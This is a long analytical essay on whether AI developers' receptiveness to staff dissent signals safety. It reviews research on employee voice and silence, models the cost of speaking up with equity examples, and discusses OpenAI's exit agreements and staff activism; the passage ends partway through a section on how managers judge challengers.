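# Receptiveness to staff dissent as an early warning of unsafe practices at AI developers, and what silencing dissent costs

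## What is claimed about dissent, and where the claims come from

Organisational dissent is when employees express disagreement with their organisation's practices, policies or decisions. Writers on the subject commonly make two claims. The first is that receptiveness to dissent gives an organisation corrective feedback, because its leaders hear about unethical conduct, impractical policies and poor decisions while they can still put them right. The second is that silencing dissent does hidden harm, including lost time, poorer decisions, strained relationships and lower motivation. Writers usually credit the first claim to a 1985 article by W. Charles Redding, a professor of communication at Purdue University, and the second to a short piece that Dale Eilerman wrote in January 2006 for mediate.com, a website about mediation.

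Both claims would be useful to anyone trying to judge an AI developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company trains a model with enormous amounts of data and computing power, tests its abilities and behavior, and then sells access to it or keeps it for its own staff. Employees may object at any of these stages. They may think the schedule leaves too little time for testing, or that a finished model is unfit for release. They may also object to the company's security against theft of the model, or to its containment, the effort to keep a model from acting outside the computer systems meant to hold it. Some object to training a more powerful model at all. Outsiders can rarely check who is right, but they may well find out how the company treated the person who objected.

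According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there, accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives" in social media posts that 100 million people saw. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up equity in the company to leave, and quoted Coxon on the competition between labs: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

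### Dissent, voice and silence

*Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale* (Kassing, 1998) sorts dissent by who hears it. Suppose a tester at an AI developer believes one week is too short to check a new model for dangerous abilities. If the tester tells the manager who sets the launch date, that is articulated dissent, which goes openly to someone able to act on it. If the tester grumbles to other testers over lunch, that is latent dissent, which Kassing also calls "antagonistic" in the abstract. People resort to it when raising concerns with management seems likely to meet hostility or achieve nothing. If the tester complains only at home, to a partner who has no say over the launch, that is displaced dissent. On Kassing's account, the choice depends on whether people expect listeners to see them as constructive critics or adversaries, and on how likely they think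 retaliation is, meaning harm an employee suffers for raising a concern.

Coxon's posts fit none of the three forms, since displaced dissent includes only what is said to family and friends. A textbook chapter, FHSU Pressbooks' *Organizational Dissent*, counts appeals to the media as an extreme form of articulated dissent. That stretches the category a good deal, because most newspaper readers have no more power over a launch date than the tester's partner does.

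Kassing's paper also introduced a questionnaire that most later research in this tradition relies on. Employees who fill it in describe their own habits of dissent, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Kassing developed it on American samples. Later researchers have often dropped the questions on displaced dissent because they proved less reliable, so this research provides the least evidence on dissent expressed outside the organization.

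Management scholars studied much the same behaviour under the names "voice" and "silence", and for two decades the two groups took little notice of each other. Voice means raising a problem or an idea with someone inside the organisation who can act on it. It overlaps heavily with articulated dissent but is a little wider, since an employee can offer an idea without disagreeing with anybody. Silence means withholding a relevant concern, so a tester who has no worries about the launch is not silent in this sense. A tester who complains every lunchtime but never to the manager is silent for the company's purposes. Silence is awkward to study because a manager who hears no objections cannot tell from that alone whether the staff are content or afraid.

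Those in charge are receptive to the extent that they invite dissent, examine it, answer it and refrain from punishing it. They need not agree with it. A manager who goes through the tester's evidence, explains why a week is enough and leaves the tester's career alone has been receptive, even if the manager turns out to be wrong about the week. Psychological safety, a term that often appears in the same discussions, is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. A team may lack that belief even when a new manager is thoroughly receptive, because its members remember how the previous manager treated dissent.

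Much of the literature singles out principled dissent, meaning dissent on grounds of conscience or public harm rather than personal advantage. In the usual definition, from a 1986 essay by the organisational scholar Jill Graham, employees protest against the way things are, or try to change it, because they conscientiously object to a policy or practice. Shahinpoor and Matt (2007), in *The Power of One*, argue that managers who learn to tell principled dissent from other criticism and opposition will come to see the dissenter as a valued employee. But motives are hard to see and often mixed. A tester who wants more time may fear for the public and also be tired of working weekends. Giving up equity, as Coxon did, is better evidence of principle than most dissenters can offer, but a sincere person can still be mistaken about the danger. For safety, the question is whether the concern is correct,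 and a self-interested complaint about a short test window may be correct.

Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It is internal if that person belongs to the organisation and external if not. The standard definition, which King (1999) quotes from a 1985 paper by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, covers reports by current and former members of an organisation, but only of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control. Including danger in the definition matters for AI developers because much of what worries their staff may be legal. Under this broader definition, the tester who warns the launch manager of a serious hazard is both using voice and blowing the whistle internally, although few people in an office would call it whistleblowing.

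### Redding's article

Redding's article, "Rocking Boats, Blowing Whistles, and Teaching Speech Communication", began as his 1982 keynote address to a conference of the Indiana Speech Association. The audience of speech teachers explains much of its content. Buzzanell (1999), in *W. Charles Redding (1914–1994)*, describes the speech in detail from a former student's standpoint.

Redding surveyed recent academic and popular writing about business and drew from it one unwritten rule of organisational life: fit in, and do not rock the boat. Redding argued that teachers of communication reinforce this rule through what they teach and what they leave out, because education has turned into vocational training and teachers want their students to succeed. Redding also argued that maxims such as "please the boss" are powerful partly because they are unstated, and wanted teachers to state them openly,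 use case studies of decisions, and make dissent and free speech prominent in the classroom.

In one exercise, students imagined a scale of decisions that might provoke dissent, from an ugly colour scheme for the office furniture at the bottom to intolerable violations of legal or moral standards at the top. They had to work out how bad a decision must be before they would object. Whistleblowing was reserved for decisions at the top of the scale, and only as a last resort. Redding recommended a "happy medium" between dissent and loyalty, and in another 1985 address named two failures of responsible communication, which were staying silent when one ought to speak and speaking when one ought to stay silent.

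Redding's article argues for teaching students differently. *The Redding tradition of organizational communication scholarship* (Buzzanell and Stohl, 1999) classes it among his problem-solution speeches, which set out a problem and then propose a remedy. Neither account of the article describes a sample of organisations, a measure of how receptive their leaders were, or a comparison of how much misconduct followed. Reporting that Redding "found" that receptiveness corrects unethical behaviour would therefore present his argument as a research result.

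Redding would probably have objected to treating the claim as established. According to Buzzanell and Stohl, he regarded such work as preliminary, left it to others to refine, and wanted hypotheses tested in laboratories and in real workplaces. The claim may still be true. Part of it is close to common sense, since leaders cannot correct a fault that they do not know about. But common sense supports only the modest version, that receptiveness makes correction possible. The 1985 article provides no evidence on whether correction then happens.

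### Eilerman's list and Dana's

The second claim, about what silencing dissent costs, draws on a passage about conflict in general. *Conflict: Cost and Opportunity* (Eilerman, 2006) discusses conflict of every kind, from war to disputes in workplaces and families. The passage lists "hidden costs of conflict" in business, which Eilerman attributes to the literature on conflict management. Later writers cite these as costs of silencing dissent rather than of conflict itself.

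Silencing dissent is different from open conflict and in one respect its opposite, because a manager who silences an objector ends an open quarrel. Eilerman's argument connects the two: conflict can be very costly when people ignore it, handle it badly or let it persist, and an objection that nobody is allowed to raise is a sort of ignored conflict. But to support the popular claim, one would have to separate the costs of ignoring a disagreement from the costs of fighting it out badly.

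*The hidden costs of conflict* (Bobinski, 2006) gives a similar list of eight costs, identified by Daniel Dana of the Mediation Training Institute: wasted time, reduced quality of decisions, loss of skilled employees, inefficient restructuring, sabotage and theft, lower motivation, absenteeism and health costs. Time, decisions and motivation also appear among the costs that writers credit to Eilerman, and both lists are about conflict.

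On wasted time, Bobinski explains that managers have to drop their own work to act as negotiators, and says that squabbling co-workers take up between 30 and 42 percent of a manager's time, but doesn't name the studies behind the figure. Whatever the true number is, open quarrels take up this time, which suggests that silencing the objectors would save a manager some of it, at least for a while, rather than waste more.

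Bobinski's point about decision quality applies better to silenced dissent. In a healthy disagreement, Bobinski writes, people explore the options and weigh the knock-on effects of each, while in an unhealthy one they deadlock, sabotage each other or give in. A silenced dissenter gives in, and the decision plausibly suffers when the only person who had seen the flaw stops mentioning it. Bobinski also cites unnamed researchers who blame chronic unresolved conflict for at least half of voluntary departures, and reports checking this with a few personnel managers, who agreed. Some of those employees may have fought too much and others may have given up trying to make themselves heard, so the figure could be evidence of harm from either conflict or silence.

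Shahinpoor and Matt come closer to stating both popular claims, that organisations which oppose dissent suffer preventable mistakes and that they create an unethical environment for their staff. As evidence, their abstract cites adult students in business classes, who say that most managers are bureaucratic and averse to constructive criticism. These reports are evidence of how common such managers are, but not of the harm their aversion does.

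Better evidence on the second claim has to come from studies of silence itself, such as Leslie Perlow's, and any harm they find has to be weighed against the burden of listening. One of ten basic postulates in Redding's 1972 book on communication was that sender and receiver both bear a burden whenever accuracy matters, as when the launch manager spends an afternoon hearing the tester out.

### From a noticed problem to an outsider's verdict

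Dissent can fail at any of several steps between a fault in an AI model and a safer decision. Someone has to notice the problem and raise it with someone who can act. The manager then has to examine the concern, though it would be easier to nod and forget it. If the concern is sound, the decision has to change. Receptiveness mainly affects whether employees speak up and how managers respond. It cannot help with a hazard that no employee has spotted, and a manager who listens carefully may still lack the authority to delay a launch.

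The losses at each of the four steps multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step goes well seven times in ten. Only about a quarter of the problems would then lead to a better decision (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). If people always spoke up, that share would rise only to about a third. An organisation could therefore become much more open and see only a modest gain in safety.

Regulators, journalists, investors and prospective employees then draw conclusions from what is visible outside the company, which is usually not much. Buzzanell recalls that Redding used to tell students about a manager who, during a consulting interview, whispered that the office was bugged and brought out a "just in case" file of memos kept for self-defence. Nobody could have learned this from the firm's written policies. Late in life, Redding judged the correlation between ethical words and ethical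 deeds in modern organisations to be alarmingly low, which suggests that an AI developer's published commitment to openness may be a poor guide to its conduct.

### Receptiveness as a cause and as a sign

The manager's decision depends on whether receptiveness causes safety, while the outsider's conclusion depends on whether it is a sign of safety. Receptiveness causes safety if making a company more receptive, without changing anything else, would make it safer. It is a sign of safety if knowing how receptive a company is helps an observer predict whether the company will do harm. Either can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

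To show that receptiveness to dissent makes AI developers safer, researchers have to compare groups that are otherwise similar. They can assign some teams at random to a manager who invites objections, or study a change that the company did not choose, such as a new law. Comparing receptive companies with unreceptive ones is not enough, because a company with plenty of money and no close rivals may find it easy both to listen to its staff and to test its models for months, and the listening may have contributed nothing to safety.

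That same comparison is enough to identify a sign, provided that observers can see the sign in time. An early-warning signal is something observable that changes before the harm and separates the organisations that will cause it from those that will not. Imagine 100 developers, 20 of which are heading for a serious accident, and suppose that 12 of those 20 visibly punish dissenters, as do 16 of the 80 safe ones. An observer who sees a developer punish a dissenter should then raise the estimated chance of an accident from 20 percent to 43 percent (12 out of 28), and one who sees no punishment should lower it to 11 percent (8 out of 72). The calculation is the same whether punishing dissenters causes accidents or pressure from competitors causes both. It requires the two rates, 12 in 20 and 16 in 80, and there are too few AI developers to estimate them from that industry alone. Researchers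 have to use evidence from other industries, where some have compared records of internal complaints with later misconduct.

Receptiveness to dissent can make a company safer and still be a poor indicator of safety. If receptive managers draw out more complaints, a safe company may have many on file and a dangerous one none, so an observer who counts complaints will rank the dangerous company as safer. Companies also have a reason to stage openness once they know that observers reward it.

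"Dissent Expression as an Indicator of Work Engagement and Intention to Leave" (Kassing and three colleagues, 2012) examined how dissent related to employees' self-reported engagement and plans to quit. Social Science Space (2012) announced the study by saying that expressing dissent can benefit employees and the health of their organisations. That may be true, but it is a causal claim, and engaged employees may simply be readier to speak up, in which case dissent would indicate engagement without causing it.

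Coxon's resignation shows how the distinction applies to an AI developer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The reply could be read as a sign of an open culture, since senior employees at many companies would not dare to agree publicly with a departing critic, but what Hubinger conceded could reasonably seem more striking. Receptiveness would have made Anthropic safer here only if what Coxon said had changed some decision about training, testing or release.

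## Why employees speak up or stay silent, and what AI companies add

A company can only listen to concerns that employees raise, and employees keep many concerns to themselves. Some fear the consequences of speaking. Others think nothing would change, or follow rules about talking to a boss that they learned long before they took the job. Staff at AI developers have these reasons for silence and some unusual ones, such as holding fortunes in company shares. A few employees also have far more power over their employer than most workers do.

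### What people don't tell their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about what they had kept from their superiors. The employees worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and were recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of the 40 (85 percent) remembered at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and nearly a quarter said they were not.

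The 85 percent counts everyone who had ever stayed silent, so it does not measure how often they did. It would be just as high if each of them had withheld one concern and raised fifty.

Thirty percent of them stayed silent for fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" or "tattletale", 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship, and 25 percent thought speaking up would be futile. Fewer feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5 percent), or worried about hurting somebody else (20 percent). A company that promised never to fire dissenters, and kept that promise, could therefore still leave most of these worries unaddressed.

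Milliken and colleagues suggest why employees are so afraid of being labeled difficult. Colleagues trust a person with that label less and stop cooperating, so the person's work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. An employee who foresees this may keep quiet even under a boss who would never punish anyone.

The interviewees most often withheld concerns about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35 percent). One in five mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. A safety concern at an AI developer may be all three at once. A tester who thinks a week is too short to check a new model is criticising a procedure and, intentionally or not, the judgement of whoever set the schedule.

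The interviewees were fairly young and were describing events from memory. A bigger problem is that the interviewers asked about silence but not about times when the same people had spoken up. People who spoke up may have been just as afraid of the label, in which case that fear would not explain who stays silent.

### Rules people bring to work

Some people stay silent without weighing any risks. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the same beliefs were held more widely, and then ran two further studies to develop questionnaire measures of five of them. The interviews covered more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, at every level and in every region, according to Edmondson in HR Magazine's *The importance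 of psychological safety*.

A blog post, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs, which amount to the following:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done, and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

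The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up may be the most harmful one at an AI developer. Someone who notices a model behaving oddly in a test often can't prove that it would be dangerous in use, and may not know how to fix it. An employee who waits for proof may not speak up until after the model has launched.

These beliefs don't necessarily feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place." That may explain why people at the high-tech company they studied held back suggestions for improvement as well as bad news. The questionnaire measures also helped predict silence after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known influences.

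Researchers disagree about whether a workplace can change such beliefs. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), Glassenberg studied four organisations, found that teammates were no more alike in these beliefs than other people, and concluded that the workplace had little effect on the beliefs. But in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that teams and whole organisations can share these beliefs. The shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open the manager was.

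Knoll and colleagues compared many more organisations, so they were better able to detect differences between them. But they could not follow employees' beliefs over time, so they couldn't show that teams had learned them from managers who were closed to dissent. People probably arrive with beliefs about authority, which the workplace then strengthens or weakens somewhat.

### How silence becomes general

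Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, tried to explain why employees throughout an organisation can stay silent. They argue that it starts with managers who dislike bad news from subordinates, keep decisions to themselves and offer few ways to comment on those decisions. Employees then work out together what this behaviour means.

Employees may well be wrong about whether their company punishes dissent. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of their work for general readers, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues assume that the dissent was the reason. The story spreads, and before long everybody believes that the company punishes critics, although the only evidence is one ambiguous event.

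Silence can then sustain itself. Nobody tests the belief because doing so seems dangerous, and senior managers may take the silence for agreement. Many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed seem to have been in this position. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it.

Morrison and Milliken propose a theory but do not test it. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The survey shows only that many supervisors did not see such encouragement. Morrison and Milliken expect shared beliefs to form faster where people are alike, stay a long time and depend on each other's work. Research teams at an AI developer work closely together, so a story about how the company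 treated one critic would probably spread quickly, and a story about a critic who changed a launch date might spread just as fast.

### A simple model of the decision

Milliken and colleagues liken the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which people weigh each possible outcome by how likely it is. In its barest form, an employee speaks up if

p × B > q × L

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, B is the value the employee puts on the change, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is what the employee would lose.

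Suppose an employee has $2 million of unvested equity, a promised stake in the company that they must stay longer to earn. If they think speaking up carries a 5 percent chance of retaliation that would cost them all of it, their expected loss is $100,000. If speaking up also has a 2 percent chance of winning an extra week of testing, that week must be worth more than $5 million to them ($100,000 ÷ 0.02) to justify the risk. Very few people would give up that much of their own money for it.

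The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | p | q | L | The change must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 5% | $2 million | $5 million |
| The employee fears retaliation more | 2% | 20% | $2 million | $20 million |
| The manager takes objections seriously | 10% | 5% | $2 million | $1 million |
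| The manager also has a record of sparing critics | 10% | 1% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Another company would replace most of the equity | 2% | 5% | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Receptiveness affects both sides of the inequality. Managers raise p by examining objections and lower q by not punishing people who object. Lowering q alone may achieve little, because if p is close to zero, even a small risk is enough to keep employees silent.

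Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* summarises a meta-analysis of 162 papers that supports treating voice and silence separately. People's sense that they could have an impact accounted for 67 percent of the predicted variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28 percent. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85 percent. Voice and silence were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.15), so an employee who raises many concerns may still be hiding the worst one. Reducing fear may draw out hidden concerns, but to get employees to look for problems and report them, a company probably also has to convince them that somebody will act.

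The calculation is very different for society. If a flaw in a model could cause $1 billion of harm, a 2 percent chance of preventing that harm is worth $20 million, 200 times the employee's expected loss. But the employee bears the loss alone and receives almost none of the benefit, so it can be sensible for the employee to stay silent even when everyone else would be much better off if the employee spoke.

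The inequality leaves out conscience. Some people speak up with no hope of changing anything, because silence would make them feel complicit. In the starting example, anyone who would pay more than $100,000 for a clear conscience should speak up even if p is zero.

The model also assumes that people calculate whether to speak up, but fear distorts that calculation. Milliken and colleagues point to research showing that frightened people more easily recall things that fit their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear* describes a more extreme case, in which people with intense fear and little time to respond freeze automatically, without calculating at all. The model is therefore a better fit for a tester who has a week to decide whether to write to the launch manager than for one who must answer on the spot when an executive asks a full meeting for objections.

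### Equity and the price of speaking

Equity can discourage dissent in two ways. An employee who speaks up may lose it, which raises L. If a successful objection delays a product and lowers the company's value, the objector's shares fall too, which lowers B.

The most direct evidence that this keeps people quiet comes from accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price and so gain value as the share price rises. Misreporting usually overstates a firm's performance to raise that price, so employees with options profit as long as nobody finds out. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the sample contained 784 class-action cases against 663 firms from 1996 to 2011, and the researchers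 compared these firms with others that faced no such allegation.

Posner (2016) reports that during the misreporting, the accused firms granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of the company's shares, compared with 1.62 percent at the other firms. Among the accused firms, those that had no whistleblower granted 2.44 percent, and those that had one granted 1.37 percent. Employees already held options on 6.14 percent of shares where nobody blew the whistle and 3.47 percent where somebody did.

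Call and colleagues think that some firms were buying silence, and the pattern looks consistent with that. But the same firms were already granting 2.17 percent before the misreporting began, so nearly two-thirds of the gap between them and the other firms already existed. Firms that grant options freely may also be more likely to misreport. The sample also contains only firms that shareholders sued, so it leaves out any firm that kept all its employees quiet and was never found out.

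Call and colleagues concede that their evidence is "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan agrees and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle and did little to crowd out their other motives. A laboratory reward is very different from a threat to someone's life savings, but the result makes the explanation that Call and colleagues favour more believable.

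*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents an argument that equity should have the opposite effect. Shareholders want the company to last, so an employee who owns part of it has a reason to stop a fraud before it grows. The paper then cites Call and colleagues among the evidence against this argument.

Equity may give employees more reason to speak up about unsafe AI than about false accounts. An employee may hope to sell before anyone notices that the accounts are false, but someone whose equity vests over several years will still be waiting for much of it if an unsafe model causes a disaster next year. However, a rushed launch that causes no disaster is good for the share price, and an employee may reasonably expect most rushed launches to go that way. The effect of equity therefore depends on how likely the employee thinks an accident is. Equity also doesn't sway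 everyone. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up equity to leave Anthropic.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the duty of secrecy

Employees who leave a company forfeit their unvested equity. In May 2024, a Vox report by Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), revealed that OpenAI had also been threatening the equity that departing employees had already earned. Its exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Strict exit agreements were common in the technology industry, but IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that the threat to vested equity was unusual.

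Suppose the hypothetical employee has $6 million of vested equity in addition to the $2 million that has not vested. Leaving quietly would cost them $2 million, but criticising the company after leaving could raise the loss to $8 million. Because the agreement was secret, someone deciding whether to join OpenAI would have had trouble finding out about it.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. If that is right, the actual rate of this kind of retaliation was zero. Yet Piper observed that nobody who had worked at OpenAI was talking. People decide whether to speak based on how likely they think retaliation is, so a threat can silence them without being carried out. An outsider who judged OpenAI by counting confiscated shares would therefore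 have found no sign of a problem.

OpenAI withdrew the threat within days. On 23 May 2024 it wrote to former employees, saying that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz quotes the company's statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from those they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

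Under the terms OpenAI announced in 2024, departing employees keep all their vested equity and make no standard promise not to criticize the company. The exception for mutual clauses may matter more than it seems, because companies are most likely to negotiate such clauses with senior people, who tend to know the most. The announcement also did not change the treatment of unvested equity, so leaving was still expensive.

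It also did not end confidentiality. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets, while a confidentiality clause forbids revealing secrets, whether or not the employee is criticizing the company. AI developers have good reasons for confidentiality, because their models are targets for theft and a detailed account of a security hole helps attackers exploit it. But a safety concern is often convincing only with those details. A former employee may be free to call a company reckless but unable to show why, so outsiders cannot check the accusation.

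Both kinds of clause mainly restrict what people tell outsiders, and an employee bound by either can still raise concerns with a manager. But the clauses also affect internal dissent indirectly. A manager has more reason to take an objection seriously if the objector could resign and explain why in public. Current staff also learn from what former colleagues say about how the company treated them.

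Enforcing confidentiality can frighten people even when it is justified. Curi's Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. Colleagues who have not seen the evidence can't tell which account is more accurate, much like those in Morrison and Milliken's example who guessed at the reason for a missed promotion.

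### A small field with a shared purpose

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Someone who wants to keep doing that work has few other places to go, and those companies may hear that they are a troublemaker before they apply. A woman in sales and trading told Milliken and colleagues that she and other women did not complain about sexual harassment because people in such an industry can get labels very quickly.

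How much this adds to L depends on the complaint. A rival may not mind that a candidate annoyed OpenAI by objecting to one product, and may even count it in the candidate's favour. But an employee who objects to the pace of the whole industry is criticising every company that might offer a similar job.

Belief in the company's mission can make employees more or less likely to speak up. Curi notes that many AI developers began as idealistic research labs that prized openness. People who joined to make AI safe will put a high value on a safer launch, which raises B, perhaps to a level that would be implausible for an employee who only wanted a salary.

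The same people may also believe that their employer is the most careful company in the field and that delaying it would help a less careful rival. An employee might value a safer launch at $6 million but think that the delay would do the equivalent of $2 million of harm by letting the rival get ahead. B is then $4 million, less than the $5 million needed in the starting example, so concern for public safety leads the employee to stay silent about a launch they think is unsafe.

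This reasoning may be correct, but staying silent also protects the employee's equity and friendships, and the employee may not know whether the reasoning or self-interest decided the matter.

### Who has bargaining power

Some AI researchers have little to fear from speaking up. Curi reports that the best are extremely scarce, and that competition between companies drove pay packages for the very top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. They also have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to say what they like on X.

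Scarcity changes almost every term in the model. Such a researcher is hard to replace, so q is lower, and managers have a reason to listen, so p is higher. Favourable vesting leaves less to forfeit, and another company would probably make up the rest. Any remaining loss matters less to someone who is already rich. A famous scientist might find losing the invented employee's $2 million a minor annoyance, even though it might be most of what a junior colleague ever expects to own.

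Speaking up is also safer in large numbers. According to Curi, more than 1,000 employees backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". If a company is willing to punish at most ten people, each signatory's risk is at most 1 percent when 1,000 people sign, compared with 50 percent when 20 sign.

Curi gives examples of what researchers have achieved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the pace of the company's technological progress ultimately drives its positions. Curi's sources also say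 executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI, so the staff may deserve only part of the credit.

These successes concern donations and legislation. A company loses relatively little by canceling a donation, and much more by holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs, so researchers who can get a donation canceled can't necessarily get a release delayed. Curi's article also relies on what people said openly or told a reporter, so it is better evidence about outspoken researchers than about colleagues who stayed quiet.

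Most staff at an AI developer are not elite researchers. A junior tester, a security engineer, a policy specialist or a contractor who reviews a model's answers may be much easier to replace. An employee whose visa depends on the job has more to lose than equity. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5 percent of interviewees blamed their silence partly on personal circumstances such as inexperience or low rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which feeling powerless played a key part in people's silence.

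This is unfortunate for safety, because the people with the least power may be the first to see a problem. Testers watch the model fail, and contractors read answers that senior staff don't have time to read. A company could listen closely to its famous scientists, and look open to anyone who follows them on X, while its testers stay silent.

A well-placed researcher can take the tester's concern to the people in charge. Complaining to coworkers over lunch normally achieves nothing, but it can help if one of them is too valuable to fire. That researcher has to hear the complaint, though, and think it worth risking some of their own credibility. Someone preoccupied with the long-term dangers of AI may not want to take that risk for an extra week of testing on one product.

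## How managers respond to dissent

Suppose the tester at the AI developer tells the launch manager that a week is too short to check the new model. A receptive manager has already invited such concerns. The manager must then examine the concern, answer it with reasons, decide whether to change the plan, and protect the tester from retaliation. Any of these steps can fail even when the others seem to go well.

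| Step | When it goes well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting | The manager asks testers for objections before setting the date. | The manager asks only senior staff, who have not seen the test results. |
| Examining | Someone competent checks the tester's evidence. | The manager thanks the tester warmly, and nobody opens the file. |
| Answering | The manager explains why the evidence did or didn't justify a delay. | The tester gets a prompt, polite "no" without reasons. |
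| Changing course or not | The decision depends on the evidence. | The company makes small changes readily but never moves a launch date. |
| Protecting | The tester's pay, projects and prospects do not suffer. | Nobody fires the tester, but the next performance review is worse. |

Outsiders mostly see the first of the five steps, the invitation to dissent, because companies like to publicise it. Even the tester who objects can't observe all five. A tester who isn't given reasons for the decision doesn't know whether anyone examined the evidence, and a bad review six months later may have nothing to do with the objection.

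### Whether open managers hear more

Managers who seem open hear more from their staff, but the difference is small. For *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied a restaurant chain in two stages, first surveying 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behaviour and their own habits of speaking up. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in how much employees spoke up, after accounting for personality, job satisfaction and other influences. However, the same employees rated both their manager and themselves, so a cheerful employee might have rated both highly.

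The second stage followed 223 shift managers for ten months and adjusted for how much each already spoke up. The additional share of variation in speaking up that bosses' openness explained fell to 2 percent, a correlation of about 0.14. Roughly, if half of the shift managers had the more open bosses, about 55 percent of that half would speak up more than the typical shift manager, compared with 45 percent of the other half.

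Openness was the only leadership style that still predicted voice at this stage. "Transformational" leadership, roughly inspiring people to pursue a vision of change, did not. An AI developer's chief executive may therefore inspire the whole staff but still hear few of their objections.

Detert and Burris suspected that a boss's openness might have a larger effect on whether staff speak up in other industries, because a cook who dislikes the boss can easily get a job at another restaurant. Openness may matter more to people who can't leave so easily, such as a tester with a lot of unvested equity. The effect was also stronger for shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers. An open boss may therefore still hear too little from an employee they rate poorly, who could be right about a hazard.

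Contrary to their expectations, MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees who got on well with their leader passed on less information about threats. Employees who prioritised such warnings tended to be senior or strongly focused on preventing problems. MacMillan and colleagues suggest that organisations may have "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders and leaders would not pay attention if they did.

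The tester knows that the launch manager also has bosses. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed employees about why speaking up seemed risky or futile. The employees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. A tester who believes the chief executive has already promised investors a launch date may therefore stay silent even if the launch manager is receptive.

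### How managers judge people who challenge them

In *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (2012), Burris compared employees who challenged existing policies with those who defended them. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, the first of his three studies covered 281 restaurants and found that employees who challenged policies tended to get worse performance ratings, while those who defended them got better ones.

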